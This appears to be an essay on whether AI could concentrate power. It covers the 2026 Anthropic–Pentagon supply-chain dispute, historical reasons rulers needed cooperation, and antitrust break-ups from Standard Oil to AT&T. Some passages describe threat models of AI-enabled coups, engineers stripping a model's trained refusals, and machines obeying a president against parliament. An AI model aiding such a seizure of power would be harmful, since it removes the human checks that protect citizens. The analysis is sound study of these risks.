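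By then, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with a model already in use. The court's majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the models and could in theory supply updates, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic objects that this reading turns a law about hostile foreigners into one that could cover every government contractor. The objection has some force, since every software company can update its products.

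The department's supporters have a better argument than the risk of sabotage. In Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues that an army can't plan properly if a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. That is a good reason for choosing a different supplier, but not for making a contractor stop using Claude for work unrelated to defence.

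On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed several rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. On 20 November the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk. The designation upheld in September remained in force.

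### Which side could compel the other

By late November, the department had been unable to make Anthropic drop its two restrictions, but Anthropic couldn't force it to remain a customer. The government could do more damage than Anthropic could, however. Anthropic told the California court that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026.

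Anthropic could refuse the government's demand for fewer limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons because most of its customers were elsewhere. Investors still wanted its shares, and it raised $81.3 billion in its stock market listing on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A small company that depended on military contracts would probably have given in. So the wealth that worries people about large AI developers also helped one of them resist government pressure.

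That resistance protects the public only if other developers refuse too, since a government may need just one willing developer. A law against mass surveillance would bind the government whichever model it used.

The government never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, so nobody knows whether a court would have allowed it. If the government had succeeded, Anthropic's contract would no longer have restricted how the department used the model it received. But developers also train models to refuse some requests, and the department would have needed engineers able and willing to remove that training.

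## Why rulers have needed other people's cooperation

The Department of War would have needed willing engineers to strip Claude of its trained refusals. Rulers and magnates have always depended on other people in this way. Armies need soldiers, governments need officials and taxpayers, companies need workers, and any of these people can refuse, strike, desert or rebel. The argument that AI could concentrate power depends on machines being able to replace them. The claim that AI is unprecedented rests mainly on the same premise, because earlier technologies changed which people rulers needed but never let them rule without people's cooperation.

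Rulers' need for other people's cooperation matters most if it is the reason people got their rights. If people got their rights for other reasons, they might keep them even after machines took over the work.

### Votes as a promise to the poor

During the nineteenth century, the rich men who governed Western countries gave the vote to poorer men, even though the new voters were likely to tax them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that the elite did so to prevent revolution. Welfare payments would have been a cheaper concession, but the elite could have stopped them once the threat of revolt passed, whereas a government that answered to poor voters would keep them going.

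In a simplified version of their model, poor people receive a transfer T in any year when they can threaten revolt, and nothing in other years. They can make the threat this year, and in each later year with probability q. If they give next year's money a weight of δ, the elite's payments are worth

T + δqT / (1 − δ)

With the vote, the poor would get T every year, which is worth T / (1 − δ). If T is $100 and δ is 0.9, the vote is worth $1,000. The payments are worth $190 if threats recur one year in ten, and $640 if they recur six years in ten. If a revolution would be worth $500 to the poor, payments are enough to prevent it when threats are frequent, but only the vote is enough when threats are rare.

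The model therefore implies that a well-organised working class may be less likely to get the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe. Its government introduced welfare programmes in the nineteenth century but kept real power from parliament until its defeat in 1918. British and French workers were less organised, and their countries extended the vote earlier.

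If revolt could never succeed, the elite in the model would offer neither payments nor votes. The model also assumes that the elite can't take the vote back, which is why the vote is worth more than a promise. A ruler whose army never disobeyed could take the vote back.

The threat here is revolt rather than a strike. Automating work would not remove it, because people without jobs can still riot. Removing it would also require machines to replace police and soldiers.

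### Who rioted and who got the vote

Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's first major reform bill in 1831, told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." Farm labourers had staged a wave of protests, known as the Swing riots, the previous autumn and winter. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the riots within 10 km of each of the 244 English constituencies. Constituencies with more riots nearby elected more supporters of reform in 1831. By their lowest estimate, the riots explain about half of the national rise in reformers' seats since the 1830 election. The number of nearby riots doesn't predict the 1830 results, which came before most of the riots, so these constituencies probably weren't already turning towards reform.

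But the labourers who rioted did not get the vote in 1832. It went mainly to men who occupied property worth at least £10 a year in towns, or rented land worth £50 a year in the counties. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a reform that leaves the poor a minority of voters does not commit the elite to anything. The 1832 act looks more like an attempt to win over the middle classes before they joined the rioters.

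The members of Parliament who voted on the bill in March 1831 seem to have had mixed motives. *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?* (Aidt and Franck, 2019) found that peaceful campaigning and the prospect of extra seats for a member's county were both important. Violence in towns had some influence, but violence in the countryside had none. The Swing riots apparently frightened nearby voters more than they frightened Parliament.

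Evidence from other countries is also mixed. *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* (Aidt, Leon and colleagues) found that credible threats of revolution regularly led to reform in nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa. *Inequality and Regime Change* (Haggard and Kaufman, 2012) examined every transition to democracy between 1980 and 2000 that appears in two standard datasets. Even on a very generous definition, only 55–58% involved a conflict between elites and masses over wealth. In the rest, foreign powers intervened, part of the ruling group broke away, or leaders gave up power because they expected to protect their interests under the new rules.

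Aleman and Yang studied transitions from 1970 to 1999 and found that demands for redistribution were not enough to explain them, and that a mobilised opposition mattered more. If so, the ability to organise gives people power even when the dispute isn't about money. An AI system that could identify organisers early would threaten that power even if no one had lost a job.

The poor may also gain less from the vote than the model predicts. *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* (2013), which Acemoglu and Robinson later wrote with two other economists, concluded that democracy does not uniformly reduce inequality.

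### Mass armies and taxes on the rich

In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied taxation in 20 countries over two centuries. They found that wars fought by mass armies led to heavy taxes on the rich, and that extending the vote alone did not. When a government conscripted poor men to fight, campaigners could demand that it "conscript" wealth too, particularly where the rich were profiting from the war. The top American income tax rate rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. Countries that stayed out of the First World War raised their top rates much less.

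Their finding weakens one piece of Acemoglu and Robinson's evidence, which is that British taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927. That period includes the First World War, so the reforms of 1867 and 1884 can't explain the whole increase.

High taxes on the rich may have helped governments secure the cooperation of soldiers and munitions workers, but wars are expensive whoever fights them, so governments may simply have needed the money. Scheve and Stasavage answer that governments could have taxed ordinary people instead, as they had in many earlier wars. Their argument is mainly about what voters considered fair. Conscripts had little chance to bargain individually, since refusing to serve meant prison or worse.

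Mass armies were a product of technology. Scheve and Stasavage, with Massimiliano Onorato, showed in a 2014 article that armies grew enormously after railways made it possible to move and supply them. They shrank late in the twentieth century, when missiles and guided bombs could do more of the damage from a distance. The United States ended conscription in 1973. Its top rate of income tax fell from 70% in 1980 to 28% in 1988, though inflation, slow growth and a change in economic ideas also contributed.

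### Coups as guesses about other officers

A government with a small professional army still has to worry about whether the army will obey. The political scientist Naunihal Singh interviewed participants in coups in Ghana and collected data on coup attempts around the world for *Seizing Power* (2014). He argues that officers mostly want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side, so each tries to guess what the others will do. He rejects the idea that a coup is a battle, which the stronger side wins, or an election, in which officers back the side they prefer.

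Suppose that ending up on the losing side costs an officer 1, and that helping a coup he disapproves of costs him v. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability p, backing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) + v, while backing the government costs p. He joins the coup if

p > (1 + v) / 2

An officer with a v of 0.2 joins once he thinks the coup has more than a 60% chance of success, even though he would prefer it to fail, but one with a v of 1 or more never joins.

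The plotters' main task is therefore to make success look inevitable, which Singh argues is why they hurry to seize radio and television stations. Senior officers can create that impression most easily because they can call meetings and send orders through normal channels. In his data, about two-thirds of coup attempts led by top commanders succeeded, compared with less than a third of those led from the lowest ranks.

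Resources alone are not enough to seize power. The men who tried to overthrow the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, the security service. But they looked nervous at a televised press conference and failed to stop Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, from rallying opposition in central Moscow. Army units hesitated, and the coup collapsed within three days.

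A coup can succeed with only a small part of the army if the rest stays out of the way. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough. A small force of obedient machines could also be enough if human officers expected it to win. Plotters would still have to convince those officers that they would win, but they wouldn't have to worry about their own troops changing sides.

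### South Korea on the night of 3 December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea already commanded the army when he declared martial law at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024. A military decree banned all political activity, including that of the National Assembly. The constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's members demand it, so the outcome depended on whether enough of them could meet. Some climbed the fence to get in. At about 1 a.m., all 190 members present, out of 300, voted to end martial law, including 18 from Yoon's party. He agreed to lift it at about 4:30 a.m.

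Soldiers' reluctance helped the members reach the vote. According to later testimony, an officer in Seoul held up the special forces' helicopters for about 40 minutes because nobody would tell him their mission. The special forces commander testified that he did not carry out an order from Yoon to drag members out of the chamber. Yoon denied giving the order. A colonel who had received similar orders said he told reinforcements to wait at a bridge and not cross it. Inside the building, most soldiers avoided using much force against the staff who had piled furniture against the doors.

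Crowds also surrounded the Assembly and blocked military vehicles, while staff inside slowed the soldiers with barricades and fire extinguishers. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it said the Assembly had been able to vote in time because citizens resisted and soldiers and police acted passively.

Probably neither the soldiers' reluctance nor the vote would have been enough alone. There would have been no vote if soldiers had emptied the chamber by midnight. Without the vote, reluctant officers would have had no clear legal reason to stop, and by morning some might have decided that Yoon was going to win. In Singh's terms, the vote changed what officers expected one another to do.

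Machines ordered to clear the chamber would not have waited at the bridge. But Yoon's plan was also hasty and sent too few soldiers too late, so it might have failed even if the soldiers had obeyed. The night is good evidence that soldiers' hesitation can give a parliament two hours to act, but much weaker evidence about how a better-prepared president would have fared.

Replacing soldiers with machines could even make a coup harder. Human soldiers waver individually, while copies of the same AI system would tend to make the same decision. A plotter could not win them over by seeming likely to succeed if their designers had reliably trained them to refuse orders against parliament. But if the designers had trained them to obey the president, there would be no human officers to stop them when the president ordered them to act against parliament.

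### Governments that live on oil

Governments also depend on people for money, but some get most of their money from oil, and many of those governments are dictatorships. Economists and political scientists use the term "resource curse" for the tendency of countries rich in natural resources to have slower growth, worse government or both.

Michael Ross, a political scientist, tested the link between oil and autocracy in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He found that countries more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, and suggested three reasons. A government with oil money can keep taxes low and spend generously, so people have less reason to demand a say in government. It can pay for more police and soldiers. And it can grow rich without the education and industrial jobs that helped people elsewhere to organise. In *The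 Oil Curse* (2012), he reported that oil-producing states were 50% more likely than others to be autocracies.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that comparing countries with one another can mislead. Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, and a country may depend on oil exports because bad government has kept other industries from developing. Using data going back as far as 1800, they tested whether individual countries became less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. They found no such effect, and some of their results suggested that resources helped democracy.

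Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014). They argued that foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry and took the money themselves. When they reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data, they found that oil had made transitions to democracy less likely since about 1980, but not before.

This is a plausible answer, because the theory concerns money that reaches the government rather than oil in the ground. It also leaves fewer decades and fewer countries to test, many of them in the Middle East. The evidence is stronger for the modest claim that oil money helps existing autocrats survive than for the claim that oil turns democracies into dictatorships.

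Norway disproves any general rule that oil destroys democracy. It was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found large oil fields in 1969, and it has remained one. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) cites a study that found a similar pattern more widely. Most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. But Norway can't show what happens when a government doesn't need its people, because oil supplies only about 30% of the state's revenue, and most Norwegians work in other industries and pay tax.

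### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine argue that AI could have the same effect as oil, but on a much larger scale. They call this the "intelligence curse", in which states and companies earn their money from AI and so lose their reason to invest in people.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an extra year of schooling costs the state $10,000 and raises a person's earnings by $3,000 a year for 40 years. At a tax rate of 30%, the state gets back $36,000 over that time, ignoring interest. If competition from AI cut the gain to $500 a year, the state would get back only $6,000, a loss of $4,000 per pupil.

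AI resembles oil in some respects. It takes enormous capital to develop, a few companies control the best systems, and a government could collect large taxes from those companies while employing few people. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, whereas oil provides about 75% of Saudi Arabia's. AI developers' revenues are still far too small for taxes on them to provide a share comparable to oil's.

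Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil in other respects. Oil states still need people to run the ministries, command the army and operate the wells, but advanced AI and robots might do all of this. AI would also keep improving, whereas oil runs out or loses value, which gives a government such as Saudi Arabia's a reason to develop other industries and the workers for them.

But the analogy also fails in ways that make AI less dangerous. An oil field can't move, so a government that controls it can keep competitors out. AI models have close rivals, and the lead changes every few weeks, so competition may pass much of the gain to customers. Oil states can also prosper when their own people are poor because they sell mostly to foreigners, whereas many AI companies sell to businesses that depend on ordinary people as customers. Drago and Laine reply that the economy could shift towards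 what states and rich owners want, such as weapons or rockets to Mars, but they don't estimate how much demand that would replace.

Even without needing their people's labour, rulers can behave very differently. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of two autocracies with similar resource income per person, a little over $8,000 a year:

| | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
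|---|---|---|
| Child deaths per 1,000 births, 1971 | 159 | 263 |
| Child deaths per 1,000 births, 2010 | 9 | 109 |

The Equatorial Guinea figure is for infants, so the two series may not match exactly, but the difference is too large for that to matter much. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to the threat of revolt. Oman's sultan came to power in 1970 during a rebellion and had reason to buy support, while the president of Equatorial Guinea could leave his people in poverty. Their explanation is close to Acemoglu and Robinson's account of rulers who make payments to people without giving them the vote.

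Drago and Laine don't think threats of revolt would protect people from a ruler with advanced AI, because surveillance could detect a rebellion early and autonomous drones could defeat it. So their argument, like Acemoglu and Robinson's model, depends on whether machines can replace the people who put down revolts.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

Chinese police already use AI to control protest. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined records of government contracts for facial recognition with data on unrest across China since the early 2010s. They found that local governments bought more of the technology after unrest, and that unrest then fell.

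Protests often die down by themselves, so a fall in unrest after police buy facial recognition is little evidence that the technology caused it. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects how many people take to the streets but doesn't depend on what the police have bought. Good weather increased unrest less in places that had bought more facial recognition. The researchers also found that the companies with these contracts later developed more software, for both private customers and the government.

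A system that recognises faces in a crowd lets the same number of police officers control more people, but the police still need officers to make arrests. The technology's own effect could be smaller than it appears from the figures, because local governments that buy cameras may also tighten policing in other ways, and censorship may remove reports of unrest.

Digital surveillance may also reduce what governments do for people. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), the political scientist Xu Xu compared Chinese counties before and after they introduced it, and found that arrests of political activists rose and spending on public services fell. Xu argues that a government has to keep the whole population content when it can't tell who its opponents are, and that surveillance lets it arrest them and spend less on everyone else. This is the most direct evidence that better information about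 people can weaken their bargaining power before anyone automates their jobs.

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman found that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to buy surveillance AI from China, especially in years of unrest. They found no such pattern in AI imports from the United States. The quality of the buyers' institutions declined around the time of these purchases, but the purchases may not have caused the decline, because governments that were already becoming more repressive would have wanted the technology anyway.

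Surveillance did not prevent the protests of November 2022, when people in many Chinese cities demonstrated against Covid restrictions, some holding blank sheets of paper. Police later used phone data and cameras to trace participants, but the government dropped most of the restrictions within about two weeks. It had other reasons, such as the economic damage and an outbreak it was failing to control, so nobody knows how much the protests contributed.

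### The people whom machines can't yet replace

Drago and Laine expect companies to automate junior office jobs first and then more senior ones, with manual work lasting longer because robots lag behind. They accept that regulation, unions, cost and cautious managers could slow this. Rulers may therefore need some people's work for a long time, perhaps permanently.

A small group can have a great deal of power if its work is essential. In *Carbon Democracy* (2011), the historian Timothy Mitchell argues that coal gave workers such power in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Miners, railwaymen or dockers could stop a country's energy supply by striking, and they used this power to win the right to vote and welfare. Oil needed fewer workers, and companies could send it through pipelines and redirect tankers around a strike. If Mitchell is right, the move to oil reduced some workers'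 political power long before AI, though miners in many countries kept winning large strikes for decades after oil became important.

The people who remain indispensable won't necessarily use their power on everyone's behalf. Suppose a ruler has $1 billion a year to spend on keeping his supporters loyal. If he needs a million of them, he can give each only $1,000, and they may prefer that he spend the money on hospitals or roads, which also benefit everyone else. If he needs only a thousand, he can give each $1 million and keep them loyal without funding hospitals. *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, makes this argument about governments in general. Partial automation could thus enrich a few engineers and generals while leaving most people nearly as powerless as full automation would.

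AI engineers have sometimes restrained their employers. About 4,000 Google employees signed a 2018 petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. But in 2025 the company dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Engineers' power depends on how hard they are to replace, and AI companies are trying to automate their work too.

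### Living from capital instead of wages

People who lost their wages could live on income from capital if they owned enough of it. Norway's government invests its oil money in a fund worth over $1.7 trillion by Drago and Laine's figures, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. Its rule is to spend about 3% of the fund a year, or roughly $9,000 a person. That is far less than a Norwegian wage, though a fund that owned a large part of a much richer AI economy could pay more.

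Even an elected government may cut such payments. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half, from roughly $2,050 to $1,022, to help close a budget deficit, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Alaskans could at least vote him out. Shares that people own individually are harder to take away than a dividend, but their owners still depend on courts and police to protect property.

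Acemoglu and Robinson give an example of ownership without political power. When communists were winning in China, the governments of South Korea and Taiwan feared revolts at home, so they gave land to peasants. South Korea redistributed half of its farmland under a reform of 1949, and Taiwan about a quarter by 1953. The land made many families better off and both countries were fairly equal afterwards, but they took decades to become democratic.

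### Rights that outlast their original causes

Democracies already spend heavily on people whose work they don't need. Public pensions cost rich countries about 8% of national output on average, and most recipients will never work again. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and workers support pensions because they expect to grow old. If hardly anyone worked, most people would no longer be taxpayers, but an even larger majority than today would want the payments to continue.

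People have also won rights without posing much of a threat. Acemoglu and Robinson concede that British women got the vote mostly because attitudes changed, since the suffragettes' bombings and demonstrations never seriously threatened revolution. They add that votes for women did little to redistribute money from rich to poor, so the elite had less reason to resist. And nobody lost the vote when the United States stopped needing a mass army, though taxes on the rich fell.

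That American example removed only one kind of dependence, since the government still needed workers, taxpayers and a large professional army. Drago and Laine think institutions eventually follow economic incentives. They cite the historian Ian Morris, who argues that societies became more hierarchical when they took up farming and freer when they industrialised. Those changes took generations or longer, so even if Morris is right, they are weak evidence about whether a democracy could protect itself during a few decades of automation. AI could also strengthen democracy, and 80,000 Hours suggests it might make direct democracy easier by combining many people's preferences.

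But institutions need people to enforce them. The South Korean Assembly's vote ended martial law because soldiers left the building and officials accepted that the law had changed. If machines did the work of those soldiers and officials, a parliament's vote or a court's order would restrain a president only if the builders had made the machines obey it and the president could not change the machines.

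## How concentrated power was undone, and when it lasted

The US Supreme Court ordered Standard Oil to dissolve in 1911, and the company obeyed before the end of the year. Few dominant companies of that period received such an order. Most lost their position because newcomers took their customers.

### Combinations that lost their markets

Between 1896 and 1904, about 1,800 American firms merged into nearly 160 combinations. Lamoreaux estimates conservatively that about a third of the combinations started with more than 70% of their market, and half with more than 40%. Newcomers entered these markets, and relatively few of the combinations stayed dominant for long.

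In 1935 Shaw Livermore published a study of 136 mergers that had once looked powerful enough to influence their markets. He classed 37% as complete failures and 44% as successes, based on their earnings from 1901 to 1932. Earnings are an imperfect guide to dominance, though, because a company can lose half its market share and still make good profits.

U.S. Steel did well for decades while its market share fell. By commonly cited figures, it made about two-thirds of American steel in 1901, half in the 1910s and a third by the late 1930s. In *The Issue of Bigness in Antitrust Enforcement*, Lamoreaux treats the decline as partly deliberate. The company's head, Elbert Gary, let its share slip below 50% in every major market to avoid prosecution. He set prices high enough for existing rivals to make money, and bought or leased much of the country's iron ore to keep new ones out. In 1920 the Supreme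 Court refused to break the company up. A few firms dominated American steel until the 1970s, and Lamoreaux blames their dominance for the industry's disastrous lack of innovation.

A company can also grow while its market share falls. If a market triples and a company's share drops from two-thirds to one-third, its contribution to the HHI falls from about 4,400 points to 1,100, but its sales rise by 50%. It may then have less control over prices but more money to spend on politics.

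New competitors became less of a threat to the largest companies after about 1920. Richard Edwards compared the 100 largest companies of 1903 with those of 1919. About two-thirds of the first group went into liquidation or lost ground within two decades, while more than 90% of the second maintained or increased the real value of their assets over half a century. The companies on the 1919 list had already survived the hardest years, so they were probably stronger. They had also learned to protect themselves with brands, research laboratories and control of raw materials and distribution.

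### Nineteen years from Ohio to the Supreme Court

Standard Oil escaped the Ohio judgment of 1892 by moving to New Jersey, and other trusts followed it there. Ohio could dissolve only the corporations it had chartered, and state lawsuits against the trusts dwindled.

Congress passed the Sherman Act in 1890, which banned combinations in restraint of trade and attempts to monopolise. Federal courts hesitated to use it against companies with valid state charters. Under the Constitution, states lose authority over any matter that falls under Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce, so judges feared that a broad ruling would take away the states' control of their own corporations. The federal government did not bring its main suit against Standard Oil until November 1906. It won at trial in November 1909 and in the Supreme Court on 15 May 1911.

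The Supreme Court adopted the Rule of Reason, under which size alone did not make a company illegal. But when a company had combined many firms and a great deal of capital, the court presumed that it meant to monopolise. Evidence that it had driven out rivals by means other than "normal methods of industrial development" made that presumption conclusive. State charters no longer protected such companies, since no state could authorise a corporation to break federal law.

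Scholars still disagree about whether the rule requires harm to consumers. According to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Standard Oil Company v. United States (1911)*, a company restrained trade "unduly" only if it caused certain outcomes, such as higher prices. Lamoreaux thinks this kind of reading is wrong, because Chief Justice White listed what Standard had done to its competitors and never tried to measure consumers' losses. If she is right, the original rule would let a court act against an AI company that shut out rivals even while its prices were falling.

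### What the 1911 break-up changed

The decree gave Standard Oil's shareholders shares in each of its subsidiaries. Someone who owned a quarter of Standard received a quarter of every successor, and so had little reason to want them to compete. The refining companies also operated far apart, and each kept whatever pipelines and sales network it already had.

By then Standard was already losing its hold on the industry. In *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases* (2001), Crandall reports that its share of kerosene sales fell from 85% in 1899 to 75% in 1906–11, while its share of gasoline fell from 85% to 66% and its share of fuel oil from 85% to 31%. New oil fields in Texas, Oklahoma, California and nearby states supplied 7% of American crude in 1899 and nearly two-thirds by 1909, and Standard could not control the pipelines there as it had in Pennsylvania.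 Crandall concludes that the case had become unnecessary. But the Texas act of 1889 had helped some of the newcomers by keeping Standard out while Gulf and Texaco were growing.

Crandall also looked for an effect of the break-up on crude oil, using yearly figures for 1889 to 1917 and allowing for economic growth and the new fields. He found no significant change in price and, if anything, slightly lower output. His data cover only six years after 1911, and the First World War disrupted several of them, so he could easily have missed a moderate effect.

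The evidence of an effect on innovation is better. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) found that oil-related patents rose by about 15% relative to patents in comparable technologies.

The break-up did not make Standard's owners poorer. *Titan Agonistes* (Reksulak, Shughart and colleagues, 2004) reports that John D. Rockefeller's fortune tripled afterwards and that the main events in the case had no statistically significant effect on shareholders' returns. Crandall found that Standard's shares did 11% worse than expected in the month the government sued, but had recovered about half of that loss five months later. Investors may have seen that the remedy was mild, or that Standard had little market power left to lose in the regions that were growing. The spread of the car would have made oil companies more valuable in any case.

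Rockefeller's wealth equalled an estimated 2.3% of American GDP in 1913, two years after the court broke up his company. There was more reason to worry about the political influence his fortune could buy after the judgment than before it.

The Supreme Court also ruled against American Tobacco in 1911. The company made about 85% of cigarettes, and that share alone contributed 7,225 points to the HHI measure of market concentration. The break-up left three companies with 37%, 28% and 15% of production, which together contributed 2,378 points. Yet the average inflation-adjusted price of the main domestic brands rose after the break-up. The new companies competed through advertising and mostly avoided price wars.

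Courts have seldom broken up companies that grew without mergers or collusion. Crandall collected 336 civil monopolisation cases that the government won or settled between 1890 and 1996. Only 63 led to a break-up or dissolution. Of these, 43 involved coordinated pricing, 17 involved mergers or acquisitions, and three involved neither. Firms that used to be independent are easier to separate. A judge refused to divide the United Shoe Machinery company because it had only one plant. Nvidia and TSMC, which grew mainly by outselling their rivals, would be unusual targets for a break-up.

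### AT&T's patents

In January 1949 the government sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, its manufacturing company, which made more than 90% of American telephone equipment. AT&T's local telephone companies bought all their equipment from Western Electric. The Department of Defense lobbied against the separation because it considered the company vital to national defence, and the 1956 settlement let AT&T keep Western Electric. In return, AT&T had to license its 7,820 existing patents without charge and stay out of other industries.

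The patents came mostly from Bell Labs, AT&T's research company, where scientists had invented the transistor and the solar cell. More than half were useful mainly outside telecommunications. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) measured how much other inventors built on them. New patents normally cite the older ones they build on, so the study compared citations to Bell's patents with citations to closely matched patents owned by other companies. After 1956 Bell's patents gained a lasting lead in citations, but only in industries outside telecommunications.

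An earlier version of the study, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), put the overall increase at 17% over five years, or about 1,000 extra citations. Most of it came from start-ups and individual inventors, whose citations rose by 32%, compared with about 6% for large, old companies. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, later credited the antitrust suit with letting the independent semiconductor industry get started.

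Free patents did little for companies that wanted to compete with AT&T. A start-up could now use Bell's inventions to design a better telephone, but AT&T's local companies refused to connect any telephone that Western Electric had not made. In other industries, inventors could reach customers without going through AT&T.

Crandall and Elzinga (2016) were more critical of remedies that restrict a company's conduct but leave it intact. They studied ten cases, including AT&T, and concluded that such remedies had either achieved nothing or probably made consumers worse off. The 1956 AT&T decree may have done little for telephone customers but still helped the computer industry a great deal.

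### AT&T's break-up

The government sued again in 1974, after competitors complained that AT&T would not connect their equipment or long-distance calls to its local networks. William Baxter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division when the trial began in 1981, resisted pressure from the Department of Defense and the Reagan administration to settle. In January 1982, AT&T gave in and agreed to spin off its local telephone companies. On 1 January 1984 they became seven independent regional companies, which had to connect every long-distance company on equal terms.

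After the break-up of AT&T, the regional companies could choose their suppliers, and Western Electric's share of their equipment purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986. Watzinger and Schnitzer compared technologies in which AT&T had been active with similar ones in which it had not. They estimate that the break-up raised patenting by 19% a year, with a margin of error from 7% to 31%. AT&T and its successors filed about a quarter fewer patents, but no fewer of the most important ones.

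Patents are a rough measure of innovation, and studies of competition policy have found conflicting results on them. Schaller (2025) cites one that found more patent filings among firms that colluded. Watzinger and Schnitzer also found a jump in research spending in telecommunications, which makes it less likely that companies had just started patenting inventions they would have made anyway.

Crandall found only one clear success, the 1984 break-up of AT&T, which he accepts increased competition. He thinks a rule requiring equal connections would have achieved the same at less cost. But the telephone regulator had already been trying to control AT&T's conduct for decades, and AT&T still had a reason to favour its own subsidiaries. The break-up removed much of that reason, but the regional companies still needed supervision. They asked the court for 35 to 40 exemptions a year in the first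 eight years, and by 1993 the average outstanding request was about four years old. Several of these companies later merged with one another, and one of them, SBC, bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name.

### Germany under occupation

The American occupation authorities in Germany could break up a company without first persuading an independent court. Their Decartelization Branch had 94 lawyers and investigators at its peak and identified 70 targets besides I.G. Farben. When the branch effectively closed in 1949, Farben was its only major success.

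Crane describes a long fight between the branch and the rest of the military government. General Lucius Clay, the military governor, wanted Germany to recover quickly and stop costing American taxpayers money, so he rejected proposals to break up the makers of ball bearings and locomotives. Many of his economic officials came from large American companies. James Martin, who resigned as the branch's chief in 1947, accused American monopolies of protecting their German business partners, which Clay denied. Britain and France gave the programme little support, and most Germans had no experience of antitrust law.

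Even Farben's break-up took seven years, from the Allied takeover in 1945 to the final division in 1952. Müller's *Sovereignty Trade-Offs between Politics and the Economy* explains that the Americans wanted many small successors so that the new democracy would be free of business influence. West German officials and businessmen resisted. According to Time's *The Heirs of I. G. Farben*, German negotiators used disagreements among the Allies to delay a decision until the Cold War made a strong West German chemical industry attractive. The result was three large companies, BASF, Bayer and Hoechst, and about a dozen smaller ones.

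The compromise still seems to have encouraged innovation. Poege (2022), in *Competition and Innovation*, found that patenting increased most in the technologies where the break-up had most reduced concentration. Other German firms filed most of the additional patents. Much else changed in Germany around 1952, but the more and less affected technologies had followed similar trends before the break-up, and the result held when Poege allowed for war damage and the division of the country.

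### The zaibatsu and their successors

The American occupation of Japan went further in one respect, because it took the owners' fortunes. The four largest zaibatsu, Mitsui, Mitsubishi, Sumitomo and Yasuda, controlled about a quarter of the capital of Japanese companies in 1945. The occupation dissolved the family holding company at the top of each one and made the families exchange their shares for government bonds that they could not sell for ten years. Inflation destroyed most of the bonds' value. A commission sold the shares to employees and the public.

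The programme achieved much less with the companies beneath the holding companies. In early 1948 officials listed 325 that they might reorganise, but they split up only 11. As in Germany, the Cold War had made economic recovery more important to Washington. The Sling's *How the “Grandpa of the VC Industry” Sabotaged the Rule of (Antitrust)* blames General William Draper, a former investment banker, for undermining the programmes in both countries. The article argues for stronger antitrust enforcement and probably overstates his role, since putting recovery first suited American foreign policy.

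After the occupation ended in 1952, many of the former zaibatsu companies regrouped. The members of each group bought shares in one another, borrowed from the same bank and held regular meetings of their presidents. The occupation had split Mitsubishi's trading company into more than a hundred firms, but most of the business was back together by 1954, and Mitsui's trading company followed in 1959.

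The new groups were much looser, however. No family could give orders to all the companies in a group, and holding companies remained illegal until 1997. Eleanor Hadley, an economist who had worked on the programme, stressed this difference in *Antitrust in Japan* (1970). Although the companies regrouped, the families never regained control of them. Standard Oil's shareholders, by contrast, kept everything they owned when the court divided the company.

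### How Venice's merchants closed their council

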